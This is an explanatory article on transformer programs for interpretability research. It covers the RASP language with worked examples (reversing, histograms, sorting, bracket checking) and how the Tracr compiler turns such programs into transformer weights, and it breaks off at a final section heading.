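# RASP, Tracr and compiled transformer programs

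## What a transformer program is and why researchers build them

A transformer program is code written in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. This match lets researchers turn such a program into the weights of a working network (the fixed numbers that determine what the network computes) and sometimes turn a network back into a program. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed the first of these languages, RASP (the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), as an abstract model of the transformer, and the others descend from it. Most of the people who now use RASP work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Explanations of trained networks are hard to verify because nobody designed the mechanisms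 inside them, but researchers can check an explanation of a network built from a program against the program itself.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or fragments of words; in many experiments with transformer programs they are single letters, digits or brackets. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. It has no recurrence or convolution to register the order of the tokens, so it also adds a vector for each position. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They built the position vectors from sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results with learned vectors. Adding the embeddings and position vectors for an input of N tokens gives a matrix x with N rows, one per position,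 and d columns (512 in the original model).

Every layer reads from this matrix and adds its output back in. The running sum at each position, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but one layer can pass information to a much later layer by writing it in directions that the layers in between don't change. The paper also points out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean something on its own.

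Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several heads, which run in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the first position takes in. With d_k for the length of the queries and keys, a head computes

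$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x) = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O$$

The matrix A is the attention pattern. It has a row for each query position and a column for each key position, and the softmax makes the weights in each row positive with a sum of one. If the query at position 4 scores equally high with the keys at positions 1 and 3 and very low with the others, row 4 of A is close to (½, 0, ½, 0), and the head outputs roughly the average of two values. Weiss and colleagues modeled attention in general as a plain average over a chosen set of positions. The division by √d_k only keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and very large scores make the softmax gradients used in training almost vanish.

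In the formula, W_Q and W_K occur only as a product, and so do W_V and W_O. Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two combined matrices, which can be studied separately. The QK matrix (W_Q times the transpose of W_K, with the scaling folded in) determines where the head reads. The OV matrix (W_V times W_O) determines what the head carries over and in which directions it writes. Each matrix is d by d but has low rank. In the original model, with 512 dimensions and heads of size 64, the rank is at most 64. Computing attention this way would be very inefficient, but it gives the same answer. Treating the heads one at a time also gives the same answer. Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the results of all the heads and multiplied them by a single output matrix, but if one cuts that matrix into a block per head, the output is a sum of separate contributions from the heads.

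When a model is trained to predict the next token, that token must be hidden from it. GPT-type language models do this with a causal mask, which sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that its weight is zero. Weiss and colleagues modelled the encoder, which has no causal mask, so every position can draw on every other.

After attention comes a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies the same function to each position separately. The function is a linear map, then a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, then a second linear map. In the original model, it widens the 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrows them again. Only attention moves information between positions. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the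 scores into probabilities. The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues consider has only an embedding and an unembedding, with no layers between them, so it can predict the next token only from the current one.

Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts each vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by learned constants. The division complicates writing the model as a program, because the divisor changes with the input and a change in one part of the vector rescales all the rest. Elhage and colleagues ignore layer normalisation because, apart from this variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

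### Circuits, features and interventions

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that produces a given behaviour, such as choosing the right type of closing bracket. Researchers find circuits by hand or with automatic search. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), they usually test a circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on a given metric when the rest of the model is disabled in a given way.

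The word "feature" has no settled definition. Roughly, it means a property of the input that the network represents. In practice, researchers look for it as a direction in the space of activations, the numbers that the network computes on a given input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and chose as their working definition a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

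Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. An n-dimensional space has only n orthogonal directions but exponentially many nearly orthogonal ones. Because these directions overlap, an active feature also produces a weak signal for several others, which is called interference. In one of their toy models, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so they interfere little, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains how a nonlinear decoder can suppress the interference that remains.

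Dictionary methods try to undo superposition by splitting activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The best-known is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network with a very wide middle, which learns to reconstruct another model's activations while keeping most of its middle units at zero. Each middle unit then gives a candidate feature direction. The reconstruction loses some information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4 cut its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. These methods may also split one concept into several features or merge several into one, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). In a trained model, it is hard to tell whether such a result is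 an error or a discovery, because there is no list of the true features to check against.

To find out what a component does, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they remove its activation, for example by setting it to zero, and measure how the output changes. If nothing changes, the component probably did not matter for that input, though another component may have compensated.

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "the capital of France is". If inserting an activation from "the capital of Italy is" moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The swap cannot reveal information that both inputs share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers can also use swaps to test a hypothesis about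 which algorithm the network runs. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and count how often its response matches the network's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as an exact abstraction of the network if the two always match.

### Why an explanation needs an answer key

Two networks can sort every list correctly using different steps, so correct outputs don't show how a network produced them. A network's method may also differ from the one a person would use. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The same review collects explanations that looked convincing but later proved false, which the field calls interpretability illusions. In one case, annotators studied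 the inputs that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT, and they assigned it quite different meanings depending on which dataset the inputs came from.

Faithfulness scores are of limited help in judging circuits. Researchers score a circuit by replacing the signals outside it, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this changes the conditions under which the circuit runs. They compared pairs of candidate circuits from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks. A standard score ranked the candidate with the worse behaviour higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method. A better search would not fix this, because the fault is in the score used to choose between candidates.

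One remedy is to build a network that runs an algorithm researchers already know. The algorithm then serves as ground truth for checking any explanation of the network. Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways to build such a network: setting the weights by hand, compiling a program into weights, or training a conventional network so that interchange interventions on it have the effects that a chosen algorithm predicts. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a looser form of the same idea. Its models follow a known decision tree, so researchers know the rule behind the behaviour but not where the weights implement it.

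Such a key gives stronger evidence against a method than for it. If a method misses a simple mechanism in clean, hand-designed weights, it has a serious defect, unless it relies on some property that only trained networks have. Finding the mechanism shows less, because training may produce weights that look nothing like a person's design. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a field which concentrates on toy models may end up favouring methods that fail on the systems that matter for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends toy models with known mechanisms for benchmarks, but treats as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. That doubt seems smaller for a network built from a program, because the program describes it correctly by construction, even if other descriptions of the same weights could also be correct.

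### From programs to weights and from weights to programs

Weiss and colleagues noted that recurrent neural networks, which read their input one token at a time, have finite automata as an abstract counterpart, while transformers had none. In their language, RASP, element-wise operations represent the feed-forward layers, and two operations, select and aggregate, represent attention. RASP leaves out what a transformer cannot do, such as loops whose number of iterations depends on the input. The original compiler calculated how many layers and heads a program needs, but the weights still had to come from training.

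Tracr, a compiler introduced by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), sets a transformer's weights directly from a RASP program instead of training them. It gives each variable in the program its own dimensions of the residual stream. The transformer is standard except that it has no layer normalisation. *Tracr* proposes using these compiled models as ground truth for testing interpretability methods, and for controlled experiments on phenomena such as superposition.

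Somebody has to write the program first, however, and nobody could write one for most of what language models do. Weiss and colleagues say they do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) use training to find the program instead. They restrict a transformer so that each component reads a fixed set of named variables and writes one new variable to a separate location. They then train it on data and mechanically convert it into Python code that computes the same function. They call such a network a Transformer Program. The researcher does not need to know the algorithm beforehand, but the network can learn only algorithms that fit the restrictions.

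Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do the inverse of what Tracr does. They start from the weights of a transformer trained in the ordinary way and try to recover a program. They first rewrite the model in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP made for the purpose. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation, but the resulting program is exponentially large, so they use causal interventions to prune it down to a short one. They want a program rather than just a circuit because a circuit usually holds for inputs of one length and one template, whereas a program gives a procedure for every length. Since these models were trained rather than compiled, there is no known mechanism to compare the extracted programs with, so Huang and colleagues judge each program by the share of inputs on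 which its predictions match the model's.

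## Writing a program in RASP

RASP programs work with sequences and matrices. On an input of n tokens, every sequence has n entries and every matrix is n by n. In the language of Weiss and colleagues, a name in a program stands for a function of the input, not a fixed sequence. For example, `indices` is the function that returns 0, 1, 2 on any three-token input, and `indices + 1` is a new function built from it. An s-op (sequence operator) is a function that turns the input into another sequence of the same length, and a selector is a function that turns the input into a matrix. The examples below show the values these functions take on a particular string, because those are easier to think about.

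### Sequences and elementwise operations

The simplest s-ops are the tokens themselves and their positions, counted from 0. A constant such as 1 is also an s-op, with the same value at every position. Elementwise operations build new s-ops by applying one function at each position separately. The table gives the values of these s-ops on the input "hey".

| Expression | Value on "hey" | Part of the transformer |
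|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | h, e, y | token embedding |
| `indices` | 0, 1, 2 | position vectors |
| `length` | 3, 3, 3 | an attention head and a feed-forward step |
| `indices + 1` | 1, 2, 3 | feed-forward layer |
| `tokens == "e"` | F, T, F | feed-forward layer |
| `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` | h, -, y | feed-forward layer |

An elementwise operation can be practically any function. Weiss and colleagues justify this with a theorem that a sufficiently large feed-forward network can approximate almost any function to any desired accuracy. A hard function therefore counts as one operation in RASP, just as adding 1 does, and you can't tell from the program how wide the network would have to be.

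### Select and aggregate

Only select and aggregate move information between positions. `select(k, q, p)` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison p, and tests every pair. `aggregate(S, v)` then averages, for each row of the matrix S, the values of v in the columns that the row has marked:

$$S_{ij} = p(k_j, q_i), \qquad \mathrm{aggregate}(S, v)_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}}$$

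As in an attention pattern, rows are queries and columns are keys. (An informal definition early in the paper has the two the other way round, but its worked examples follow this convention.) For instance, `before = select(indices, indices, <)` marks, for each position, the positions to its left. On "hey" it gives this matrix, with 1 for a marked pair:

```
        h  e  y
   h    0  0  0
   e    1  0  0
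   y    1  1  0
```

The value of `aggregate(before, indices + 1)` is 0, 1, 1.5. The last row averages 1 and 2. The first row has nothing to average, so it takes the default value 0. Programmers can pass a different default as a third argument.

The selector represents a head's attention pattern, and `aggregate` represents the head's weighted average of its values. When a row of the selector marks only one position, RASP copies the value at that position without averaging, so a program can move letters as well as numbers. On "abc", `aggregate(select(indices, indices + 1, ==), tokens, "!")` fetches each right-hand neighbour and gives b, c, !.

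Programs can also combine selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`. Attention heads have no natural equivalent of this, and Tracr does not support it in general.

### Reversing a string

To reverse a string of length n, position i has to fetch the token at position n − 1 − i, so the program must compute n. Attention averages values rather than summing them, so sending a 1 from every position and collecting them all gives 1 for every input. Practical-session slides on the language of Weiss and colleagues show this mistake and then the solution, which is to send a 1 from position 0 and a 0 from everywhere else. The average is then 1/n. For a string of five tokens, *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) shows the result as 0.2 at every position, and an elementwise step inverts it to 5.

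```
select_all = select(1, 1, ==);
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(indices == 0));
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==);
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

The first line compares the constant 1 with itself, which marks every pair. `indicator` turns true and false into 1 and 0. On "hey", `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0, so `flip` is:

```
        h  e  y
   h    0  0  1
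   e    0  1  0
   y    1  0  0
```

Each row marks one position, and the last line copies the tokens from there to give "yeh".

### Counting how often each token occurs

A histogram gives each position the number of times its own token occurs in the input.

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
hist = selector_width(same_token);
```

On "hello" the selector is:

```
        h  e  l  l  o
   h    1  0  0  0  0
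   e    0  1  0  0  0
   l    0  0  1  1  0
   l    0  0  1  1  0
   o    0  0  0  0  1
```

`selector_width` counts the marked positions in each row, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

This operation is a shorthand for select and aggregate. The trick used for `length` doesn't carry over directly, because it needs one position that every row has marked, and here the rows have no such position in common. Weiss and colleagues add position 0 to every row, invert the average as before, and then correct for the addition. In condensed form, for a selector `sel`:

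```
light0 = indicator(indices == 0);
or0    = sel or select(indices, 0, ==);
and0   = sel and select(indices, 0, ==);
width  = 1 / aggregate(or0, light0) - 1 + aggregate(and0, light0, 0);
```

For the first "l" in "hello", `or0` marks positions 0, 2 and 3. The average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, which inverts to 3, and subtracting 1 leaves 2. The original row does not include position 0, so the last term adds 0. For "h", whose original row includes position 0, the inverted average is 1, subtracting 1 leaves 0, and the last term adds 1 back.

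If the input starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, position 0 is never included in the count, so the last term is unnecessary, which saves a head. Earlier work found that many heads in the language model BERT attend to separator tokens, apparently when their usual function doesn't apply. Weiss and colleagues suggest that such tokens may also help heads count by giving them a neutral position.

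### Sorting distinct numbers

A number's position in a sorted list is the count of numbers smaller than it. The program computes this count for each number and then moves the number to that position.

```
lower  = select(tokens, tokens, <);
target = selector_width(lower);
move   = select(target, indices, ==);
result = aggregate(move, tokens);
```

On the input [3, 1, 2], the two selectors are:

```
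lower                       move
        3  1  2                         3  1  2
   3    0  1  1                place 0  0  1  0
   1    0  0  0                place 1  0  0  1
   2    0  1  0                place 2  1  0  0
```

The row widths of `lower` are 2, 0, 1. In `move`, each output position selects the number whose target is that position, which gives [1, 2, 3].

The comparison has to be strict. Lindner and colleagues print this program with `<=`, though they describe it as selecting smaller tokens. With `<=`, the count for each number includes the number itself, so the targets become 3, 1, 2. Nothing then goes to place 0, the target for the number 3 is past the end of the list, and the output is [0, 1, 2].

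Duplicates also break the short version. On [2, 1, 2], both 2s have target 1, and the last place stays empty. The full program of Weiss and colleagues breaks ties by position, so that a token also counts any equal token to its left:

```
lower = select(keys, keys, <) or
        (select(keys, keys, ==) and select(indices, indices, <));
```

The separate name `keys` lets the program sort one sequence by the values of another.

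### Checking two kinds of bracket

The last example checks whether round and curly brackets are each balanced, ignoring how the two kinds interleave, so it accepts "({)}". Weiss and colleagues call this task shuffle-Dyck-2 and took the method from an earlier hand-built transformer.

```
def frac_prevs(sop, val) {
    prevs = select(indices, indices, <=);
    return aggregate(prevs, indicator(sop == val));
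}
def pair_balance(open, close) {
    return frac_prevs(tokens, open) - frac_prevs(tokens, close);
}
bal1 = pair_balance("(", ")");
bal2 = pair_balance("{", "}");

negative = bal1 < 0 or bal2 < 0;
had_neg  = aggregate(select_all, indicator(negative)) > 0;

select_last = select(indices, length - 1, ==);
end_0 = aggregate(select_last, bal1 == 0 and bal2 == 0);

shuffle_dyck2 = end_0 and not had_neg;
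```

`frac_prevs` gives the share of tokens so far, including the current one, that equal a given symbol. The balance of a bracket type is the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones. Shares work as well as counts here, because the program only tests whether the balance is negative, zero or positive. On "({)}" the balances are:

| | ( | { | ) | } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `bal1` | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
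| `bal2` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

Neither balance goes below zero and both end at zero, so the output is true at every position. On ")(", the round-bracket balance is −1 and then 0. It ends at zero, but `had_neg` averages the indicators 1 and 0 to ½. The program rejects the string because this average is above zero.

Lindner and colleagues extend this program to n bracket types and call it "dyck-n". In formal language theory, that name refers to a stricter language in which every closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so it excludes "({)}".

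### Reading off layers and heads

Weiss and colleagues give a rule for working out the size of transformer that a program needs:

- Each aggregation is an attention head, and it goes in a layer after all of its inputs.
- Each elementwise operation goes in the feed-forward part of the earliest layer that has all of its inputs.
- Aggregations in the same layer that use the same selector can share a head.

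"Thinking Like Transformers" doesn't count a separate layer for elementwise steps that use only tokens and indices, as if the embedding already supplied their results. Tracr puts these steps in a feed-forward layer, so its models can be one layer deeper than the paper's counts.

In `reverse`, the aggregation inside `length` is a head in layer 1, and the feed-forward part of that layer computes `length - indices - 1`. The selector `flip` depends on this result, so the second aggregation goes in layer 2. The program takes two layers with one head each.

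The double histogram gives each position the number of distinct tokens that occur as often as its own. In "aaabbccdef", "a" is the only letter that occurs three times, "b" and "c" both occur twice, and "d", "e" and "f" occur once, so the output is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. With a BOS token in front, the program is:

```
hist  = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, ==), assume_bos = True);
first = not has_prev(tokens);
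same_count_reprs = select(hist, hist, ==) and select(first, True, ==);
hist2 = selector_width(same_count_reprs, assume_bos = True);
```

`has_prev` checks whether the same token has already occurred, so `first` marks one representative of each distinct token. `hist` and `has_prev` each need a head, and both fit in layer 1 because neither depends on the other. `hist2` needs both results, so its head goes in layer 2. The program therefore has two layers and three heads. Weiss and colleagues list it as two layers and two heads in their table of sizes because they count only the heads in the widest layer.

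| Program | Layers | Heads in widest layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Histogram, with BOS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Histogram, without BOS | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Double histogram, with BOS | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sort, with BOS | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two bracket types | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The bracket checker's total is four heads, while the paper gives three. All four calls to `frac_prevs` share one head, `had_neg` and `end_0` each use one in layer 2, and the fourth computes `length`, which `select_last` needs.

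These numbers are upper bounds for the task, since a better program may need less. The practical-session slides also compute `length` by finding the position with no right-hand neighbour and then broadcasting its index. This takes two aggregations in a row, so `reverse` would need three layers. Counts can also be too low if a dialect has stronger operations. RASPy, Alexander Rush's Python variant of Weiss and colleagues' language, sums the selected values instead of averaging them, and its layer counts may be too low by a factor of two.

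The rule may also explain the results of an experiment in which other researchers rearranged the layers of language models. Performance fell when they moved feed-forward layers towards the bottom, and rose when they moved attention layers there and feed-forward layers to the top. Weiss and colleagues point out that before the first aggregation each position holds only its own token and index, so there is little for further elementwise steps to compute. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after the results were known.

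### What the language rules out

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) presents the language as a small subset of Python in which every line calls a core function or another RASP program, with no branching or loops. A program can still choose between two values at each position, as in the `if` expression in the first table, because that is an elementwise operation. It can also contain a loop over a list of bracket types, because the list's length doesn't change with the input. But it cannot repeat a step until the input is sorted, or go through the tokens one by one updating a running state, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

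Answering "Who is Ben's sister's husband?" from family facts in the input takes two lookups. The first finds the sister, and the second, in a later layer, uses her name to find her husband. A longer chain of relatives needs more lookups in the program. Zhou and colleagues note that a model that generates text one token at a time has an outer loop, since it can write intermediate results into its context, but that loop is outside the program.

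The other restriction is that a selector decides about each pair of positions by looking at those two alone. This makes it difficult to match nested brackets, because whether an opening bracket is the partner of a given closing bracket depends on all the brackets between them. Weiss and colleagues solve this by computing two numbers for each bracket in earlier layers: its nesting depth and its place among the brackets of the same depth. For "(())()" the depths are 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and the places are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. (The paper gives the last place as 3, which would make the method fail.) A closing bracket's partner has the same depth and the place just before its own, which a selector can check from the two positions. The whole program takes four layers with at most two heads each, however many types of bracket there are.

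### Common mistakes

Averaging symbols is probably the easiest mistake to make. If a program stores a, b and c as 1, 2 and 3, averaging an "a" and a "c" gives 2, which is the code for "b". Symbols are safe to aggregate only where each row marks at most one position, and Lindner and colleagues' compiler has the same requirement for symbolic values. To average a true-or-false property, the programmer first converts it to numbers with `indicator`. *TracrBench* (2024) uses language models to write RASP programs, and in its prompt it recommends aggregate for shifting elements around and warns against other uses.

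Empty rows cause errors that are harder to see, because the default value can look like a real result. On "hey", `aggregate(before, indices)` gives 0, 0, 0.5. The first 0 means there was nothing to the left, and the second is the index of the "h". Aggregating `indices + 1`, as in the earlier example, or choosing −1 as the default distinguishes the two cases. Real attention cannot have an empty row, since its weights always add up to one, so Tracr sends the attention to the BOS token when a selector row is empty.

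Lindner and colleagues point out that `length` fails under a causal mask because it has to attend to later positions. With the mask, each position averages only over itself and the positions before it, so `length` on "hey" gives 1, 2, 3. In `reverse`, `length - indices - 1` is then 0 everywhere, so the program returns "hhh". But `frac_prevs` becomes simpler, because the mask already excludes later positions.

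### Does sorting show that sparse attention is weaker?

Standard attention scores all n² pairs of positions, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. Sparse attention permanently leaves out some pairs to reduce the computation in a layer to O(n log n) or O(n). In RASP terms, it forces certain entries of every selector to be false. Weiss and colleagues argue that every variant limited to O(n log n) operations loses expressive power, because a RASP program can sort inputs of any length over any alphabet, and sorting is known to need at least on the order of n log n operations.

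That doesn't follow. If a task needs at least n log n operations, a budget of n log n may be enough. The bound could only rule out smaller budgets, such as O(n).

Even there, the argument has a gap, because the n log n bound applies only to algorithms that learn the order of items solely by comparing them in pairs. A transformer also has feed-forward layers, which in RASP can compute anything. Suppose the alphabet has 100 tokens. Position 0 can attend to all n positions and average 100 indicators, one per token, to get each token's share of the input. In the next layer, every position reads these shares from position 0 and, knowing n, works out which token belongs in its place. This is counting sort, and it uses about 2n pairs of positions. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers with a single layer of full attention, which sorted about as well as two-layer ones, apparently by a similar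 method.

Counting sort needs a fixed alphabet, and their argument covers arbitrary ones. But RASP also doesn't limit the precision of its numbers. For any finite alphabet, position 0 could average suitably weighted token codes into one number that encodes the whole input, and an elementwise step could decode and sort it. A real network lacks the precision to do this for long inputs, though limited precision also restricts how many different tokens it can distinguish.

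Sparse attention breaks this sorting program. If a mask stops position 0 from attending to position 2, then on [3, 1, 2] the count of values smaller than 3 leaves out the 2, so 3 and 2 both get target 1. A network with that mask would need a different sorting program, and the argument doesn't rule one out.

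## Compiling a program into weights with Tracr

To compile a RASP program, Tracr needs a vocabulary (the set of tokens that can occur in the input) and a maximum input length. A RASP program works on inputs of any length, but a compiled model has a fixed number of position vectors, so it only accepts inputs up to the chosen length.

The example below gives each position the share of tokens so far that are "x", for a vocabulary of four letters and inputs of up to five tokens. It is the `frac_prevs` function from the bracket checker, in Tracr's Python version of RASP:

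```python
is_x  = rasp.numerical(rasp.Map(lambda t: int(t == "x"), rasp.tokens))
prevs = rasp.Select(rasp.indices, rasp.indices, rasp.Comparison.LEQ)
frac_prevs = rasp.numerical(rasp.Aggregate(prevs, is_x, default=0))

model = compiling.compile_rasp_to_model(
    frac_prevs,
    vocab={"a", "b", "c", "x"},
    max_seq_len=5,
    compiler_bos="bos",
)
```

`Map` applies a function at each position, and `numerical` sets how the model stores the result. For the input "xacx", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

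Lindner and colleagues divide the compilation into six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph of its operations.
2. List the values that each s-op can take.
3. Translate each operation separately into an attention head or a feed-forward block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Give each s-op its own part of the residual stream and join the blocks into a model.
6. Convert the model into ordinary weight matrices.

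### Tracing the program and listing its values

Tracr starts from the output, `frac_prevs`, and works backwards through everything that output depends on. This gives a graph with five nodes: the two inputs `tokens` and `indices`, then `is_x`, the selector `prevs` and `frac_prevs`. The graph excludes any code that doesn't affect the output.

The compiler then goes through the graph from the inputs to the output and lists the possible values of each s-op. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. In this example, `tokens` has four possible values, `indices` has five (0 to 4), and `is_x` has two (0 and 1). Tracr needs these lists because it stores most variables with one dimension per possible value.

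Some lists include values that never occur. In `reverse`, each position computes `length - indices - 1` to find its partner. For inputs of up to five tokens, Tracr lists 0 to 5 for `length` and 0 to 4 for `indices`, and combines every value of one with every value of the other. This gives ten possible results, from −5 to 4, each with its own dimension. Only 0 to 4 ever occur, so half of the dimensions are always empty.

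### Craft, the language in between

Tracr translates the program into an intermediate language called Craft before writing any matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language, which sits between a programming language and machine code. Craft is a small linear-algebra library in which every dimension has a name, such as `tokens:x`, `indices:3` or `is_x`.

The names make it much easier to build a network by hand. In an ordinary matrix, a programmer has to remember which row belongs to which variable, and adding a variable can shift all the others. In Craft, the programmer describes a linear map by what it does to named directions, for example sending `tokens:x` to `is_x` and every other token to zero. Craft then matches the names when it joins components that use different dimensions. A Craft model can already run on an input, and it doesn't depend on a particular transformer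 implementation.

A variable in Craft has one of two encodings. A categorical encoding is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical encoding stores the value as the magnitude along a single dimension. In the example, `tokens` and `indices` are categorical, and `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical.

### Elementwise operations as feed-forward blocks

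For a categorical input, the feed-forward block is a lookup table. Multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row of the matrix, so Tracr puts the output for each value in that value's row. For `is_x`, the table has one column, with a 1 in the row for "x" and a 0 in the rows for "a", "b" and "c".

A function of two categorical inputs needs a hidden unit for every pair of values. If u_i is the dimension for value i of one input and v_j the dimension for value j of the other, the unit for the pair computes

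$$h_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i + v_j - 1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit outputs 1 if both values are present, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and 0 otherwise. The second matrix of the block then acts as a lookup table over the pairs. For functions of three or more inputs, Tracr repeats this construction.

A table doesn't work for a number stored in a single dimension, because a matrix can only multiply that number by a constant. Tracr instead divides the range of the number into buckets, one around each value on the list from step 2, and assigns an output to each bucket. The function is then a staircase. Two hidden units can make one stair at the point t, with a large number L for its steepness:

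$$\mathrm{step}_t(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(L(x-t)+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(L(x-t))$$

This function is 0 if x is below t − 1/L and 1 if x is above t, with a short straight ramp in between. Adding up such stairs, scaled to different heights, gives a piecewise linear function that is correct for every listed value, provided no listed value lies on a ramp.

Suppose a program needs 1/x − 1, and x can be 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. The correct outputs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Tracr can place steps halfway between neighbouring inputs, at 7/24, 5/12 and 3/4, and make the output drop by one at each. The block never calculates a reciprocal, and for an input of 0.9 it would return 0.

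The staircase can give wrong results if the list of values is incomplete. Lindner and colleagues write that step 2 always finds every value an s-op can take, and sometimes more, but Tracr's code misses some values for averages. It divides only 0 and 1 by each possible number of positions, so the list for `frac_prevs` is 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The correct value at the end of "xxa" is 2/3, which isn't on the list. This doesn't matter in the example, because no later step uses `frac_prevs`. But if the program went on to test whether the share is above 0.6, 2/3 would land in the bucket for 1/2 and the test would probably give the wrong answer.

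### A selector as an attention head

Tracr gets a head's QK matrix (where it reads) from the selector and its OV matrix (what it carries over) from the aggregation.

The selector `prevs` marks every key whose index is at most the query's index. Since `indices` is categorical, Tracr can write this comparison as a table with a row for each query index and a column for each key index:

```
                  key index
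                0  1  2  3  4
   query   0    1  0  0  0  0
   index   1    1  1  0  0  0
           2    1  1  1  0  0
           3    1  1  1  1  0
           4    1  1  1  1  1
```

Multiplying the table by a one-hot query on one side and a one-hot key on the other looks up a single entry, so the score is 1 for a marked position and 0 for any other. This is why Tracr accepts only categorical keys and queries.

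These scores have two problems. First, the softmax turns a difference of 1 into a ratio of e, about 2.7, so the unmarked positions would still receive a good deal of attention. Second, if all scores in a row are 0, the softmax spreads the attention evenly, so a row that marks nothing gives the same pattern as a row that marks everything.

Tracr solves the first problem by multiplying all scores by 100 and the second by giving the BOS token a score halfway between a marked and an unmarked position. With W̃ for the table above, the full matrix is

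$$W_{QK} = 100\,\left(\tilde{W} + \beta\, x_{\text{one}}\, x_{\text{bos}}^{\top}\right), \qquad \beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here x_one is the direction of `one`, a dimension that contains 1 at every position, and x_bos is the direction of `tokens:bos`, which contains 1 only at the BOS token. Their product adds β to the score between any query and the BOS token and changes no other score. On "xacx", with the BOS token in front, the scores are:

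```
          bos    x    a    c    x
   bos     50    0    0    0    0
   x       50  100    0    0    0
   a       50  100  100    0    0
   c       50  100  100  100    0
   x       50  100  100  100  100
```

In the row for "a", two positions score 100. Relative to each of them, the BOS token has a weight of e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 × 10⁻²², and an unmarked position has e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The attention on "x" and "a" is therefore ½ each, accurate to far more digits than the computer stores. Without the factor of 100, "x" and "a" would get only 0.30 each, and the head would output 0.41 instead of ½.

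The first row shows a query that marks nothing. The BOS token has no index, so every ordinary position scores 0. The BOS token has the highest score, 50, and gets all the attention. The OV matrix maps the BOS token to the default value 0, so an empty row outputs 0, as it does in RASP.

For the other positions, the OV matrix has a single non-zero entry, which copies `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. At the last position, the head averages the `is_x` values 1, 0, 0 and 1 and writes ½.

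### Layers, subspaces and matrices

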